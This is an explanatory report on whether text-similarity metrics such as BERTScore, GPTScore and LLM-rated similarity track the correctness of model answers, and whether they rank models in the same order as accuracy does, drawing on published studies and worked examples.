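Researchers first noticed these failures in machine translation. Saadany and Orăsan changed one word in each of 100 restaurant reviews, either harmlessly or in a way that reversed the sentiment. The reversed reviews had an average BERTScore of 0.85, within 0.03 of the score for the harmless changes. For the reference "Their pizza is the best, if you like thin crusted pizza", BERTScore correctly ranked replacing "crusted" with "layer" above replacing "best" with "worst", but only by 0.90 to 0.86.

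BERTScore could rate a wrong translation of one sentence above an acceptable translation of another. A translation that turned a tweet about happiness into one about anger scored 0.89. Another tweet's translation scored 0.52, although human annotators accepted that it kept the sentiment. The tweets also provide some evidence in BERTScore's favor. On the English ones, its average fell steadily as the damage to the sentiment grew, while the average of METEOR, an older metric that also matches synonyms, hardly changed.

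A follow-up by Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021), *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems*, uses the reference sentence "What is this amount of happiness, I don't understand!" A translation with "anger" in place of "happiness" has a BERTScore of 0.85. The paper also gives a score of 0.79 for a correct paraphrase that uses "cheerfulness", but this isn't comparable with the 0.85 because it comes from Sentence-BERT, which compares one embedding per sentence. Sentence-BERT ranked the two sentences correctly, scoring the "anger" translation at 0.61. The paper reports no BERTScore for the paraphrase.

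The same paper compared BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore with human ratings of how well 400 translated tweets conveyed the original feeling. In 300 of the tweets, the translation had an error that affected only the sentiment. None of the metrics had a correlation above 0.39 with the human ratings, and BLEU had the lowest, at 0.16.

Negation is harder still, because a single short word reverses the meaning of a sentence. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) review the earlier evidence in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. In one experiment, BERT completed sentences that state what category a thing belongs to, and it predicted the same category with and without "not". Another study compared 20 sentences with their negations and got high similarity scores from BERTScore and Sentence-BERT. Larger studies of many metrics and many kinds of error found that most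 of the metrics handled negation poorly and differed strongly from human ratings.

Anschütz and colleagues also showed that training can reduce the problem. They built a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half negations and half paraphrases, and trained a sentence encoder on it. On a benchmark of translation errors, the encoder's measured sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65. They did not test BERTScore with a retrained encoder, but the result suggests that the embeddings cause much of the problem.

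### Numbers

Many short answers are numbers, and *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how BERTScore handles them in financial text. In its opening example, three sentences report that revenue increased by 3.56%, 4% and 40%. The 3.56% and 4% sentences score 0.964 against each other. The 4% and 40% sentences score higher, at 0.976, although 40% is ten times 4%.

The researchers made about 38,000 test items by collecting sentences from social media, financial news and company filings and changing one number at a time. Some changes were random shifts in size, and others followed rules, such as moving a date, adding a decimal or turning 1,000 into 10,000. BERTScore passed a test if it gave a higher score to the pair whose numbers were closer. The table shows the results for bert-base-uncased.

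| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closest variant of a sentence scores above the farthest | 92.1% | 83.1% |
| Kendall's τ for ranking all variants of a sentence | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Closer pair scores higher, across two different sentences | 67.3% | 48.2% |

FinBERT, a version of BERT with further training on financial documents, did no better. Its results were within two percentage points of these.

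Within one sentence, BERTScore responds to the size of a numerical error, though imperfectly. Across sentences it does much worse, and on the rule-based changes it does no better than guessing. Averaging probably explains part of this. A large error in a long sentence can lower the score less than a small error in a short one, because the long sentence has more unchanged tokens.

Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to how tokenizers split numbers and to greedy matching, which they say pairs "4" with "40" because the two share a digit. Splitting explains why 3.56% scored relatively low. The tokenizer turns "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", and all three have to be matched to tokens in a sentence whose only number is "4". But "40" is a single token in their own list, so splitting can't explain the score of 0.976. A simpler explanation is that "4" and "40" both fit after "increased by",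 just as "great" and "terrible" both fit after "The novel is".

In the example, exact match treats 3.56% and 40% as equally wrong when the reference is 4%, but BERTScore gives both sentences more than 0.96.

### Reversed conclusions and rejected predictions

Two studies from 2026 compared BERTScore with LLM judges on the output of recent models. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested seven models on writing the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The models received the abstracts of those earlier studies in one condition and the same abstracts with their factual claims negated in another. All seven models turned the negated claims into coherent but false conclusions.

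A panel of three LLM judges scored the models' conclusions against the published ones on a scale from 0 to 5. The models averaged between 2.55 and 3.16 with the true abstracts and between 0.98 and 1.19 with the negated ones. Their BERTScore averages stayed about the same, at 0.835 to 0.855 with the true abstracts and 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated ones. For five of the seven models, the false conclusions had slightly higher BERTScores, though the differences were well within the margin of error.

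The judges' verdicts are credible here. Ha and colleagues had nine people with medical or biological training grade a sample of the conclusions from two of the models, and the judges' scores correlated with the human grades at 0.65 to 0.81. That sample did not include conclusions from negated abstracts, but a conclusion that states the opposite of the reference is clearly wrong. BERTScore still rates it highly because it covers the same treatments, patients and outcomes in the same vocabulary.

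*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on short phrases, which are closer to labels. In its benchmark, AI systems must name research directions that were obscure in their early years and later became important to a given field. The references and predictions are phrases such as "parameter-efficient tuning". An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepts a prediction only if it names the same specific topic as a reference.

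Zhou and colleagues list the GPT-5.4 prediction with the highest BERTScore for each of seven references in the field of large language models. Only one was a true match, "parameter-efficient finetuning", which scored 92.0 out of 100. The judge rejected the other six, which scored between 86.7 and 91.2. One of them paired automated program repair with the use of scaling laws in model development. In two of the six cases, GPT-5.4 had also made a correct prediction that scored lower than the wrong one. For a reference about how language models understand long contexts, a correct prediction about the limits of context windows scored 90.1, while a wrong one about "mechanistic understanding deficits", which shares only the word "understanding" with the reference, scored 91.2. For a reference about models that retrieve documents, the correct "retrieval-augmented generation" scored 89.6, while a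 wrong prediction about models that reason by running code scored 89.8.

Zhou and colleagues used RoBERTa-large without rescaling and report that even unrelated phrases from the same field score above 85. Rescaling with b = 0.83 would help readers somewhat by lowering the rejected predictions to between 0.22 and 0.48 and the true match to 0.53, but it would not correct the two reversed rankings. The examples illustrate failures but do not show how often BERTScore ranks a wrong phrase first.

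### What BERTScore does better than n-gram metrics

Zhang and colleagues, who designed BERTScore, validated it against human ratings of the quality of translations and image captions, using the output of 363 systems. BERTScore agreed with the ratings of single translations much better than BLEU did. Kendall's τ was 0.55 for German to English, compared with 0.42 for BLEU, and 0.40 for Czech to English, compared with 0.23.

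How well BERTScore agrees with human ratings of captions depends on the version of the score. Across twelve captioning systems, BERTScore recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as a human's. The correlation was only 0.32 for F1, the version that Zhang and colleagues recommend in general, 0.09 for ROUGE-L, and roughly zero for BLEU.

BERTScore also handles changes in word order better than ROUGE-L and BLEU do. Zhang and colleagues tested the metrics on sentence pairs in which swapping words may have changed the meaning, as when "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore scored a true paraphrase above a false one 68.5% of the time, compared with 53.6% for ROUGE-L and 52.7% for BLEU, which are both close to chance. Output 3 contains this kind of error, and BERTScore can't be relied on to catch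 it because it gets nearly a third of such comparisons wrong.

BERTScore can at least give output 4, "A follows from B", some credit for the similarity between "follows" and "entails". But this correct answer outranks the wrong answer "B contradicts A" only if the encoder gives "follows" and "entails" a higher cosine similarity than "contradicts" and "entails", by enough to make up for the extra word "from".

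Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote that BERTScore "finds it difficult to detect factual errors". They ranked 560 translations from most to least similar to their references, once by human rating and once by BERTScore, and listed cases where the two rankings were far apart. In one translation, job seekers lacked knowledge of English, where the reference had German. Human raters put it 558th and BERTScore put it 131st. BERTScore also underrated a translation that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres, where the reference had 5ft 11in. Human raters put that one 124th and BERTScore put it 551st.

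## What does GPTScore measure, and does it track accuracy?

BERTScore marked a translation down for converting units, but a person who knows that 1.80 metres is about 5ft 11in would not. Large language models also have that kind of knowledge, and from 2023 on many researchers used them to score text. This work produced two different measurements, and researchers call both a GPT score.

GPTScore in the original sense uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, while LLM-rated similarity is a number that a model writes when asked how alike two texts are. Anyone can collect such ratings through a chat window, but GPTScore requires the probability of every token. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) put the two methods in separate categories in their survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* and noted that companies with closed models often withhold token probabilities.

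### The GPTScore formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, assumed that a good text will be more probable than a bad one if a prompt first describes the task and the quality of interest. The scoring model writes nothing. The software feeds it the prompt followed by the output, and adds up the log-probabilities of the output's tokens:

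GPTScore = Σ wₜ × log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S))

Here hₜ is the output's token at position t, and wₜ is its weight. The template T combines a task description d, a definition a of the quality being scored, and a context S, which may be the source text or the reference. For example, the template for scoring a summary's factual accuracy is "Generate a summary with consistent facts for the following text", followed by the article, "Tl;dr" and the summary.

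That prompt contains no reference, so the result is not a similarity score. Another template gives the model the reference, tells it to rewrite that text with consistent facts, adds "In other words", and ends with the output. Even then, an output identical to the reference has no fixed score. The maximum is 0, which would require the model to assign every token a probability of 1. ROUGE and BERTScore give an exact match a score of 1, but a GPTScore of −3 is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring model, the prompt and the length of the text.

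### A wrong label in a probable sentence

The table shows three ten-token answers to the same question, with invented probabilities. The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log-probability, which puts the score back on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, expected wording | ten at 0.9 | −1.05 | 0.90 |
| Wrong label, expected wording | nine at 0.9, label at 0.1 | −3.25 | 0.72 |
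| Right label, less expected wording | ten at 0.7 | −3.57 | 0.70 |

The scoring model penalizes the wrong label by giving that token a probability of only 0.1. But the correct answer's unusual wording slightly lowers the probability of every token, so it scores below the wrong answer.

The score also depends on length. Fu and colleagues weight all tokens equally, which could mean a weight of 1 each (the sum) or of 1/n each in a text of n tokens (the average). Under the sum, the wrong label lowers the score by log 0.9 − log 0.1 = 2.20 at any length. But every extra token with probability 0.9 lowers it by another 0.105, so a correct answer of 31 tokens would score −3.27, just below the wrong answer of ten tokens. Under the average, the wrong label has less effect in longer answers, as it does in ROUGE and BERTScore. With one wrong label at 0.1 and the other tokens at 0.9, the geometric mean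 is 0.43 for three tokens, 0.72 for ten and 0.88 for a hundred.

A correct label can also lower the score if it is rare. If the label in the table's first answer had a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.9, that answer's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.81 with no loss of accuracy. A clumsy but correct sentence also scores lower, because fluent text is more probable.

When the prompt contains no reference, the scoring model relies only on what it learned in training, and it may assign a higher probability to a widespread misconception than to the truth. Including a reference partly corrects for this, but it may also raise the scores of outputs that repeat the reference's wording.

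### Choosing the likeliest label

Token probabilities can yield a real classification if the software compares the labels with one another. For each label y in the label set, it computes the log-probability of y after the question x, and it picks the highest:

predicted label = the y in the label set with the largest log p(y | x)

Suppose a model gives "entails" a probability of 0.20, "contradicts" 0.06 and "neutral" 0.02. All three are low because the model could have continued in many other ways, but the prediction is clearly "entails". The evaluator can check it against the reference and report ordinary accuracy. GPTScore doesn't compare the labels with each other. It would score the output "contradicts" as log 0.06, which doesn't show that "entails" was more than three times as likely.

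The most likely label is the answer of whichever model supplies the probabilities, which can be the model under test or a separate scoring model that may itself be wrong. Label length and frequency can still distort the choice. For instance, summing log-probabilities tends to favor "Plausible" over "Not Plausible" because each additional token lowers the sum. To reduce these distortions, evaluators can divide the sum by the number of tokens, or subtract the log-probability that each label has without the question.

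In their dialogue tests, Fu and colleagues used a method close to this one. They gave the scoring model a conversation, a question such as whether the AI's responses were correct, and the options "Yes" and "No". They used the log-probability of "Yes" as the score and did not compare it with that of "No". A conversation with probabilities of 0.40 for "Yes" and 0.55 for "No" would therefore score higher than one with 0.30 and 0.10, even though "No" was the more probable answer for the first conversation.

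### What Fu and colleagues found

Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore with 19 scoring models, from an 80-million-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They scored summaries, translations, dialogues and descriptions of data tables, and compared the scores with human ratings of 22 qualities, from fluency to likeability. They did not use exact match or classification accuracy.

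The table gives correlations with those ratings for selected qualities. The GPTScore column is the average over the scoring models when the prompt names the quality.

| Human rating | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | GPTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of news summaries (Newsroom) | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Consistency of news summaries (SummEval) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Share of the reference's content covered (REALSumm) | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
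| Informativeness of restaurant descriptions (BAGEL) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy of Chinese–English translations (MQM) | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Factuality of one-sentence summaries (QAGS-XSUM) | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

GPTScore did best on coherence and worst on factuality, the quality closest to correctness. Part of that gap probably comes from the data, because the Newsroom summaries came from seven systems, which may have differed widely in quality, while a single model wrote all 239 factuality summaries. GPTScore's factuality correlation of 0.20 still beat those of ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, which were about zero, but it is far too low for judging single answers.

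Naming the quality in the prompt made little difference on summaries. Without the instruction, the score's average correlation with factuality was 0.19 instead of 0.20, and its correlation with coherence did not change. This suggests that the score mostly reflected how probable the summary was in general, and that asking for "consistent facts" did not make it a measure of factual accuracy.

The wording of the question mattered more for dialogue. When a mid-sized GPT-3 model scored how interesting replies were, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.49 with the best prompt, which also asked whether the reply was specific and engaging.

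The scoring model mattered too. On whole conversations, the average correlation was 0.54 for text-davinci-001 and 0.14 for text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model of the same size that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. All of these models are now very old. A current model has far more factual knowledge and would probably give false statements lower probabilities, but length, wording and label frequency would still affect its scores.

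The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says GPTScore can be used to measure factual accuracy in texts generated from data, among other uses. However, Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore on such texts only for informativeness, naturalness and fluency.

### Asking a model how alike two texts are

Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2024) use "GPT score" in its other sense in *Multi-Modal Forecaster*. They trained and tested models that predict the next days' weather reports or nurses' notes, and had GPT-4o compare each prediction with the real text. Their prompt asks for only a number from 1 to 10. A 10 means that the two texts "convey almost identical information", and a 1 means that the information is entirely different or unrelated.

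Other researchers have used similar prompts with different scales. *Trustful LLMs* (2024) uses a "GPT-Similarity" prompt with a scale of one to five stars. *SMART* (2025), a test of mathematical problem solving, uses a scale from 1 to 100 on which the top score means nearly identical meaning, structure and content. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 4, with an instruction to ignore writing style.

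None of these scales makes clear how to score a contradiction. Output 2 of the running example, "B contradicts A", concerns the same pair of sentences as its reference and the same kind of relation, so the two texts are not "unrelated", but they do not convey the same information either. A model that follows Kim and colleagues' instructions could reasonably give the output a 2 or a 7.

The problem grows with the length of the text, because two long answers can agree on the topic and nearly all the details while differing in the one word that makes an answer right or wrong. In a football example from Gao and colleagues, the article describes how Tottenham brought on Andros Townsend with seven minutes left and the pundit Paul Merson criticised him. In the summary, Merson is the player who came on. The summary gets 2 out of 5, but the prompt in this example is for rating factual consistency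 and includes an instruction to penalise invented facts. A prompt about similarity alone would give the model less reason to focus on the name.

Prompts that ask for correctness usually include explicit rules for such cases. One in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also uses a scale from 1 to 5, but it requires all essential information, including numbers and dates, forbids contradictions and allows extra details. Those extra details could lower the score under *SMART*'s definition of a top score. A prompt in *xVerify* (2025) asks the model to reply "Correct" or "Incorrect" instead of using a scale. The judge in *Pass or Fail?* that gave 0 to a completely wrong mathematics answer was also grading correctness. It had a set of marking rules and the role of a strict examiner.

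Similarity ratings, like ROUGE-L, can give a wrong answer partial credit for being on topic. A model that is right half the time could therefore have a higher average score than a model whose answers are all correct but loosely worded.

### Evidence from forecasts

Few published studies, even from 2025 and 2026, compare either score with accuracy on the same outputs. The recent prompts above show that researchers still collect similarity ratings, but a prompt can't show how those ratings relate to accuracy.

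Kim and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Besides the similarity rating, they had GPT-4o compare each prediction with the real text line by line and count the correct, incorrect and missing facts, from which they computed an F1 score. This score relies on an LLM judge's counts, and the paper reports no accuracy for the text. The table shows results for predictions one day ahead. The Llama models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the hybrid is the researchers' own model, which combines text with numerical data.

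| Method | Weather: rating (1–10) | Weather: fact F1 | Medical: rating (1–10) | Medical: fact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the previous day's text | 7.68 | 0.599 | 3.62 | 0.459 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on text | 7.34 | 0.558 | 3.35 | 0.466 |
| Llama, text and numbers, no examples | 4.23 | 0.292 | 3.97 | 0.397 |
| Hybrid | 5.10 | 0.557 | 4.22 | 0.456 |

Copying yesterday's weather report got the highest rating of all eleven methods. This is consistent with its fact F1, which was also the highest, presumably because weather reports change slowly. The hybrid's rating is harder to explain, because it was more than two points lower than the fine-tuned Llama's even though their fact F1 scores were almost identical.

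Ranking the eleven methods by the rating and by the fact F1 gives the same order for 47 of the 55 pairs of methods on the weather data, but for only 24 on the medical data, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The medical differences are small, so noise may explain much of the disagreement. Still, the same model produced both scores from the same texts, and they led to different conclusions about which method was better.

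Some methods predicted the next day's temperature along with the text, so the ratings can also be compared with the accuracy of numerical forecasts. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy by root mean square error, the typical size of an error, in degrees Fahrenheit. Giving Llama one worked example raised the rating of its weather text from 4.23 to 6.77 but barely changed its temperature error, from 7.15 to 7.09. Fine-tuning improved both, to 7.42 and 5.24. The hybrid had the smallest temperature error of these methods, below 4.9, but its text was rated 5.10.

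## Do similarity scores rank models in the same order as accuracy?

On the nurses' notes, GPT-4o's similarity ratings and its counts of correct facts ranked the forecasting methods in almost unrelated orders. Those texts were long, and the methods differed little in quality. When answers are short labels and models differ a lot, average similarity can rank models almost exactly as accuracy does, even though it gives wrong labels substantial credit.

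### The strongest evidence for agreement

*Super-NaturalInstructions* collects 1,616 language tasks with written instructions and holds out 154 of them to test models on tasks they had not seen in training. Some of the test tasks require a label and others a title or a rewritten question, so the paper uses ROUGE-L as a single score for all of them.

To check that choice, they compared several models' average ROUGE-L with their accuracy on each task type usually treated as classification, where the reference is very short. The Pearson correlation was 0.970. The two scores visibly differed on some types, which the researchers attributed to free-text tasks being categorized as classification. A free-text answer can share words with the reference without matching it, so it can get a partial ROUGE-L score but zero for exact match.

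The correlation is between averages, so it is evidence only of system-level agreement. It also pools models and task types. If every model does well on one task type and poorly on another, ROUGE-L and accuracy will both be higher on the easier type. This raises the correlation but doesn't show that ROUGE-L ranks models in the same order as accuracy within a type.

Even a correlation of 0.970 leaves room for close models to change places. If one predicts accuracy from ROUGE-L along the best straight line, then

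typical error = (standard deviation of the accuracies) × √(1 − 0.970²)

The square root is 0.24, so if the accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the typical error would be about 5 points. ROUGE-L would then separate a model at 50% from one at 80%, but not one at 72% from one at 75%. The models in the paper were far apart, with average ROUGE-L scores on the English test tasks ranging from 30.2 out of 100 for a T5 model without instruction tuning to 62.0 for Tk-Instruct, the researchers' own model.

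The paper reports a still higher correlation, 0.998, this time with human preference. Crowdworkers compared the outputs of several systems with the references on 60 tasks, and the researchers counted how often the workers rated the output at least as good as the reference. Workers can prefer an answer for reasons other than its correctness.

The level of a similarity score is hard to interpret on its own. One simple baseline ignores the question and copies the answer from a random worked example in the prompt. On the 35 non-English tasks it scored 50.3, while InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model, scored 52.8. The test labels are balanced, so on classification tasks the baseline amounts to random guessing. Its score combines lucky right answers with partial credit for wrong ones. A reader who saw only InstructGPT's 52.8 would not know how close that was to guessing.

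### Why a high floor can leave the ranking intact

Let a be a model's accuracy, r the average similarity score of its right answers (1 if they are all exact matches) and w the wrong-answer floor. Then

mean score = a × r + (1 − a) × w = w + a(r − w)

If r and w are the same for every model, and r is larger than w, the mean score rises linearly with accuracy. The two measures then rank the models identically, and their Pearson correlation is exactly 1. This holds however high the floor is, provided it stays below r.

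The level of the scores and the distance between them do change. The table uses r = 1. The floor of 0.67 is the ROUGE-L score for wrong labels on the entailment task, and 0.95 is roughly the BERTScore of output 2 in the invented example.

| | Model at 90% accuracy | Model at 50% accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Similarity score, w = 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
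| Similarity score, w = 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.02 |

A model that gets half the questions wrong can therefore average 0.975. One could in principle undo the inflation by solving the equation for accuracy:

a = (mean score − w) / (r − w)

If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers average 0.95 (the floor), a mean similarity of 0.975 implies an accuracy of 50%. If the floor is 0.94, the same mean implies 58%, so an error of 0.01 in the floor shifts the estimate by eight points. Measuring the floor also requires knowing which answers are wrong, and an evaluator who knows that can already calculate accuracy.

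Small gaps are also harder to measure with a similarity metric. Suppose two models are right on 80% and 75% of questions, and each answers a separate set of 500. Under exact match, the gap between them is about 1.9 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the gap. If the same answers are scored with a metric for which r = 0.97 and w = 0.92, and differences in wording move individual scores up or down by about 0.03, the gap falls to 1.1 standard errors. The evaluator would need about three times as many questions to bring it back to 1.9.

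### When the ranking reverses

The derivation assumes that all models share the same r and w, but w depends on how a model fails. Suppose model X gets 80% of the entailment questions right and responds to the rest with unusable text, such as a refusal, that shares no words with the reference. Model Y gets only 60% right, but it always answers with a label from the label set. X's wrong answers have a ROUGE-L of 0 and Y's have 0.67, so the averages are

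X: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80

Y: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.67 = 0.87

The less accurate model wins by seven points. When r = 1, the reason is easiest to see from the points each model loses:

1 − mean score = (1 − a) × (1 − w)

The similarity score a model loses through errors is its error rate multiplied by the average loss per error. X makes half as many errors as Y but loses three times as much on each, so it has a lower similarity score despite being more accurate. X would need an accuracy above 87% to overtake Y on similarity.

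Differences in r can do even more damage. Suppose model Z introduces every label with "The answer is". Its right answers then have a ROUGE-L of 0.67 and its wrong labels 0.44. If Z chooses the right label 90% of the time, its average is 0.64. A model that always answers with a bare wrong label averages 0.67. Z's parsed accuracy is 90% and the other model's is 0%, yet ROUGE-L ranks Z lower. (Exact match would give both models 0, so it would not reveal the difference either.)

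Models in *Super-NaturalInstructions* had less opportunity to differ in these ways. Every prompt in the main comparison contained a definition of the task and two worked examples, which showed what an answer should look like. This probably made the models' errors more alike and may partly explain why the correlation was so high.

### Human ratings of short and long answers

Doostmohammadi and colleagues compared similarity scores with human ratings of correctness in 2024, using models that are now old. They took 15 questions from each of 20 tasks and collected answers from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and GPT-SW3, a model trained mainly on English and the North Germanic languages. Three people rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 3, and the study used the majority rating as the target.

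With only three possible ratings, many pairs of answers tie, which makes ordinary rank correlations unreliable. The researchers therefore used a version of pairwise accuracy that also gives credit for correctly predicted ties. They counted two metric scores as tied if they differed by less than a margin, which they chose for each metric to give its best result. The two answers in a pair come from the same task but can come from different models and respond to different questions, so the figures below measure agreement on single outputs, not on the ranking of whole models.

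| Pairwise accuracy, English | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge, with the reference | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 as judge, without the reference | 0.69 | 0.50 |

ROUGE-L nearly matched GPT-4 on short answers, even though some tasks have labels that share words. The mean-score equation suggests that this is because wrong labels within a single task tend to get similar scores, all lower than the right label's. ROUGE-L therefore usually ranks models in the correct order, even if their scores are too high.

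BERTScore did much worse than ROUGE-L on short answers. One possible reason is its wider margin for ties. BERTScore seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, and its best margin was 0.133, compared with 0.061 for ROUGE-L. With a margin of 0.133, a right label scored 1 and a wrong label scored 0.953 would count as a tie.

The long-answer figures are worse than they look. About 56% of pairs across all the English tasks had equal human ratings, so a metric that called every pair a tie would score about 0.56. If the long-answer tasks had a similar share of ties, only GPT-4 with the reference did slightly better than that.

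GPT-4's score as a judge fell by 0.25 on short answers and 0.09 on long ones when the reference was removed from its prompt. Without the reference, GPT-4 has to solve the task itself, and it became too lenient. With the reference, it matched the human rating on 88% of the answers that people had rated completely wrong, but without it, on only 65%. On answers that people had rated completely right, its agreement hardly changed (81% with the reference and 84% without).

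Doostmohammadi and colleagues also compared GPT-4 as a judge with human raters at the system level. They averaged the correctness ratings from each, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 12 combinations of model, training language and test language. GPT-4's averages were all within four points of the human averages, and both sets of averages ranked the models in nearly the same order.

In Swedish, ROUGE-L's pairwise accuracy on short answers dropped to 0.82, while GPT-4's stayed at 0.93 when it was given the reference. Some models trained on Swedish replaced the label "troligt" (likely) with the synonym "sannolikt" (probable). ROUGE-L gives such an answer 0, so a model that often uses the synonym has a lower r than one that uses the label.

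### Narrow ranges on recent models

Similarity scores also tend to be close for models of very different ability. *Pass or Fail?*, the study of Greek school examinations, tested four models on two sets of open-ended questions, one from entrance examinations for selective schools and the other from the national university entrance examinations. The target was the grade from 0 to 1 that an LLM judge, Gemma-3-27B, gave each answer using marking rules.

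The university set also had multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which the researchers scored by exact match. The last column of the table gives those results. All figures are percentages.

| | School: BERTScore | School: judge | University: BERTScore | University: judge | University, closed questions: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 84.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 | 66.1 |
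| Gemma-4-26B | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 | 49.5 |

BERTScore ranges from 64% to 71%, a much narrower range than the judge's grades, which run from 31% to 84%. On the school examinations, both scores still ranked the four models in the same order. On the university examinations, they agreed on the order of only two of the six pairs of models. BERTScore ranked Qwen3-32B last, although the judge graded it highest, and Llama-3.1-8B second, although the judge graded it far below the others.

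The judge was an imperfect standard, as the researchers found that it sometimes gave a quarter of the marks just for effort. But the exact-match scores, which come from different questions, support its ranking. They reverse the order of the two strongest models but agree with the judge on the other five pairs of models. BERTScore agrees with the exact-match scores on three pairs.

The mean-score equation shows how compression can lead to reversal. If right answers scored only five points higher than wrong ones on BERTScore, Qwen's 45-point lead over Llama in the judge's grades would shrink to about two points of BERTScore. A difference in style that favored Llama by more than two points would then reverse the order.

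The results by subject are consistent with this. Qwen had the highest BERTScore of the four models in mathematics, physics, history and computer science, but the lowest in Ancient Greek, Latin, economics and biology. In Latin, Qwen's BERTScore was 53.3 and Llama's was 62.1, but the judge gave Qwen 66.1 and Llama 32.7. Qwen may have formatted or phrased its answers differently in the subjects where it ranked last.

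The range is narrower still in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, which tested four open models on 11,515 Reddit questions from September 2025. The models' BERTScores spanned only 1.5 percentage points, and the cosine similarity between embeddings of whole answers ranged only from 99.10% to 99.51%. But their ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 9% to 20%.

A ranking can be reliable even when the scores fall in a narrow range. The best and worst models on BERTScore, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, differed by 0.91 standard deviations of the individual scores, which is a large effect by the usual convention. With so many questions, even the difference of 0.04 points between Gemma2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B was statistically significant. This means that the difference in similarity would probably recur on similar questions, but not that either model is right more often.

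The study has no measure of correctness to compare with the similarity scores, because its references are summaries of Reddit users' replies. Llama-3.1-8B wrote those summaries and was also one of the models tested, so its answers may resemble the references in style. The researchers also used a separate language model to check whether each answer followed logically from its reference. Gemma2-9B, which had ranked last on BERTScore, ranked first on this check at 9.0%, followed by Mistral-7B at 8.7%, Llama-3.1-8B at about 4% and GPT-OSS-20B at about 3%.

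### Good models that write too much

Length is one of the clearest ways models differ in r. *MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models on summarization. It measured factual correctness with an LLM judge, which breaks the output and the reference into lists of claims and computes an F1 score from the claims they share. Mistral Large 3 ranked first on factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore, and GPT-OSS 120B ranked second on factual correctness but 29th on BERTScore.

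Both models wrote long summaries, which lowered their BERTScores. The judge condensed a wordy summary into about as many claims as a short one, so padding had little effect on the judge's score. The researchers traced the disagreement between the two scores to six models whose summaries were on average more than three times as long as the references. The other 33 models ranked consistently on both scores.

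The wide range of quality among the 39 models probably helped the rankings agree. SmolLM 1.7B, for example, wrote only 40% of its summaries in German. Models that often wrote in the wrong language tended to do badly on the other metrics too, and almost any metric can rank them near the bottom.

When *MÖVE* tested question answering, penalizing long answers did not distort the ranking as it had for summaries, because the wordiest models were also weak. SmolLM 1.7B, for example, wrote answers 52 times as long as the references. GPT-OSS 120B, which BERTScore had ranked so low on summaries, came first on both factual correctness and SemScore, another embedding-based similarity score. A similarity score can therefore appear to rank models well on one task because the wordy models happen to be weak, and fail on another where a strong model is wordy.

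Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, found a similar pattern when comparing metrics with human ratings. They gave four models 50 questions in Portuguese about the ocean and the climate, and asked for answers of no more than one short sentence. Native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5.

| | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Human correctness (1–5) | Human completeness (1–5) |
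|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.81 | 4.57 | 3.95 |
| DeepSeek | 0.46 | 0.80 | 4.71 | 4.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.79 | 4.46 | 4.14 |
| Sabiá-3 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 4.74 | 4.70 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore rank the models identically, and both put Sabiá-3, a model developed for Portuguese, last, although the human raters put it first. Sabiá-3's answers tended to be longer than the prompt allowed, which lowered their word overlap but led to high marks for completeness.

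The evidence on correctness is weaker than the reversal suggests. The best and worst models differed by only 0.28 points, there were just 50 questions, and agreement between raters was slight to moderate (κ from 0.13 to 0.50). On individual answers, each similarity score had a near-zero correlation with human ratings of correctness, possibly in part because the raters considered nearly all the answers correct, so their ratings varied little.

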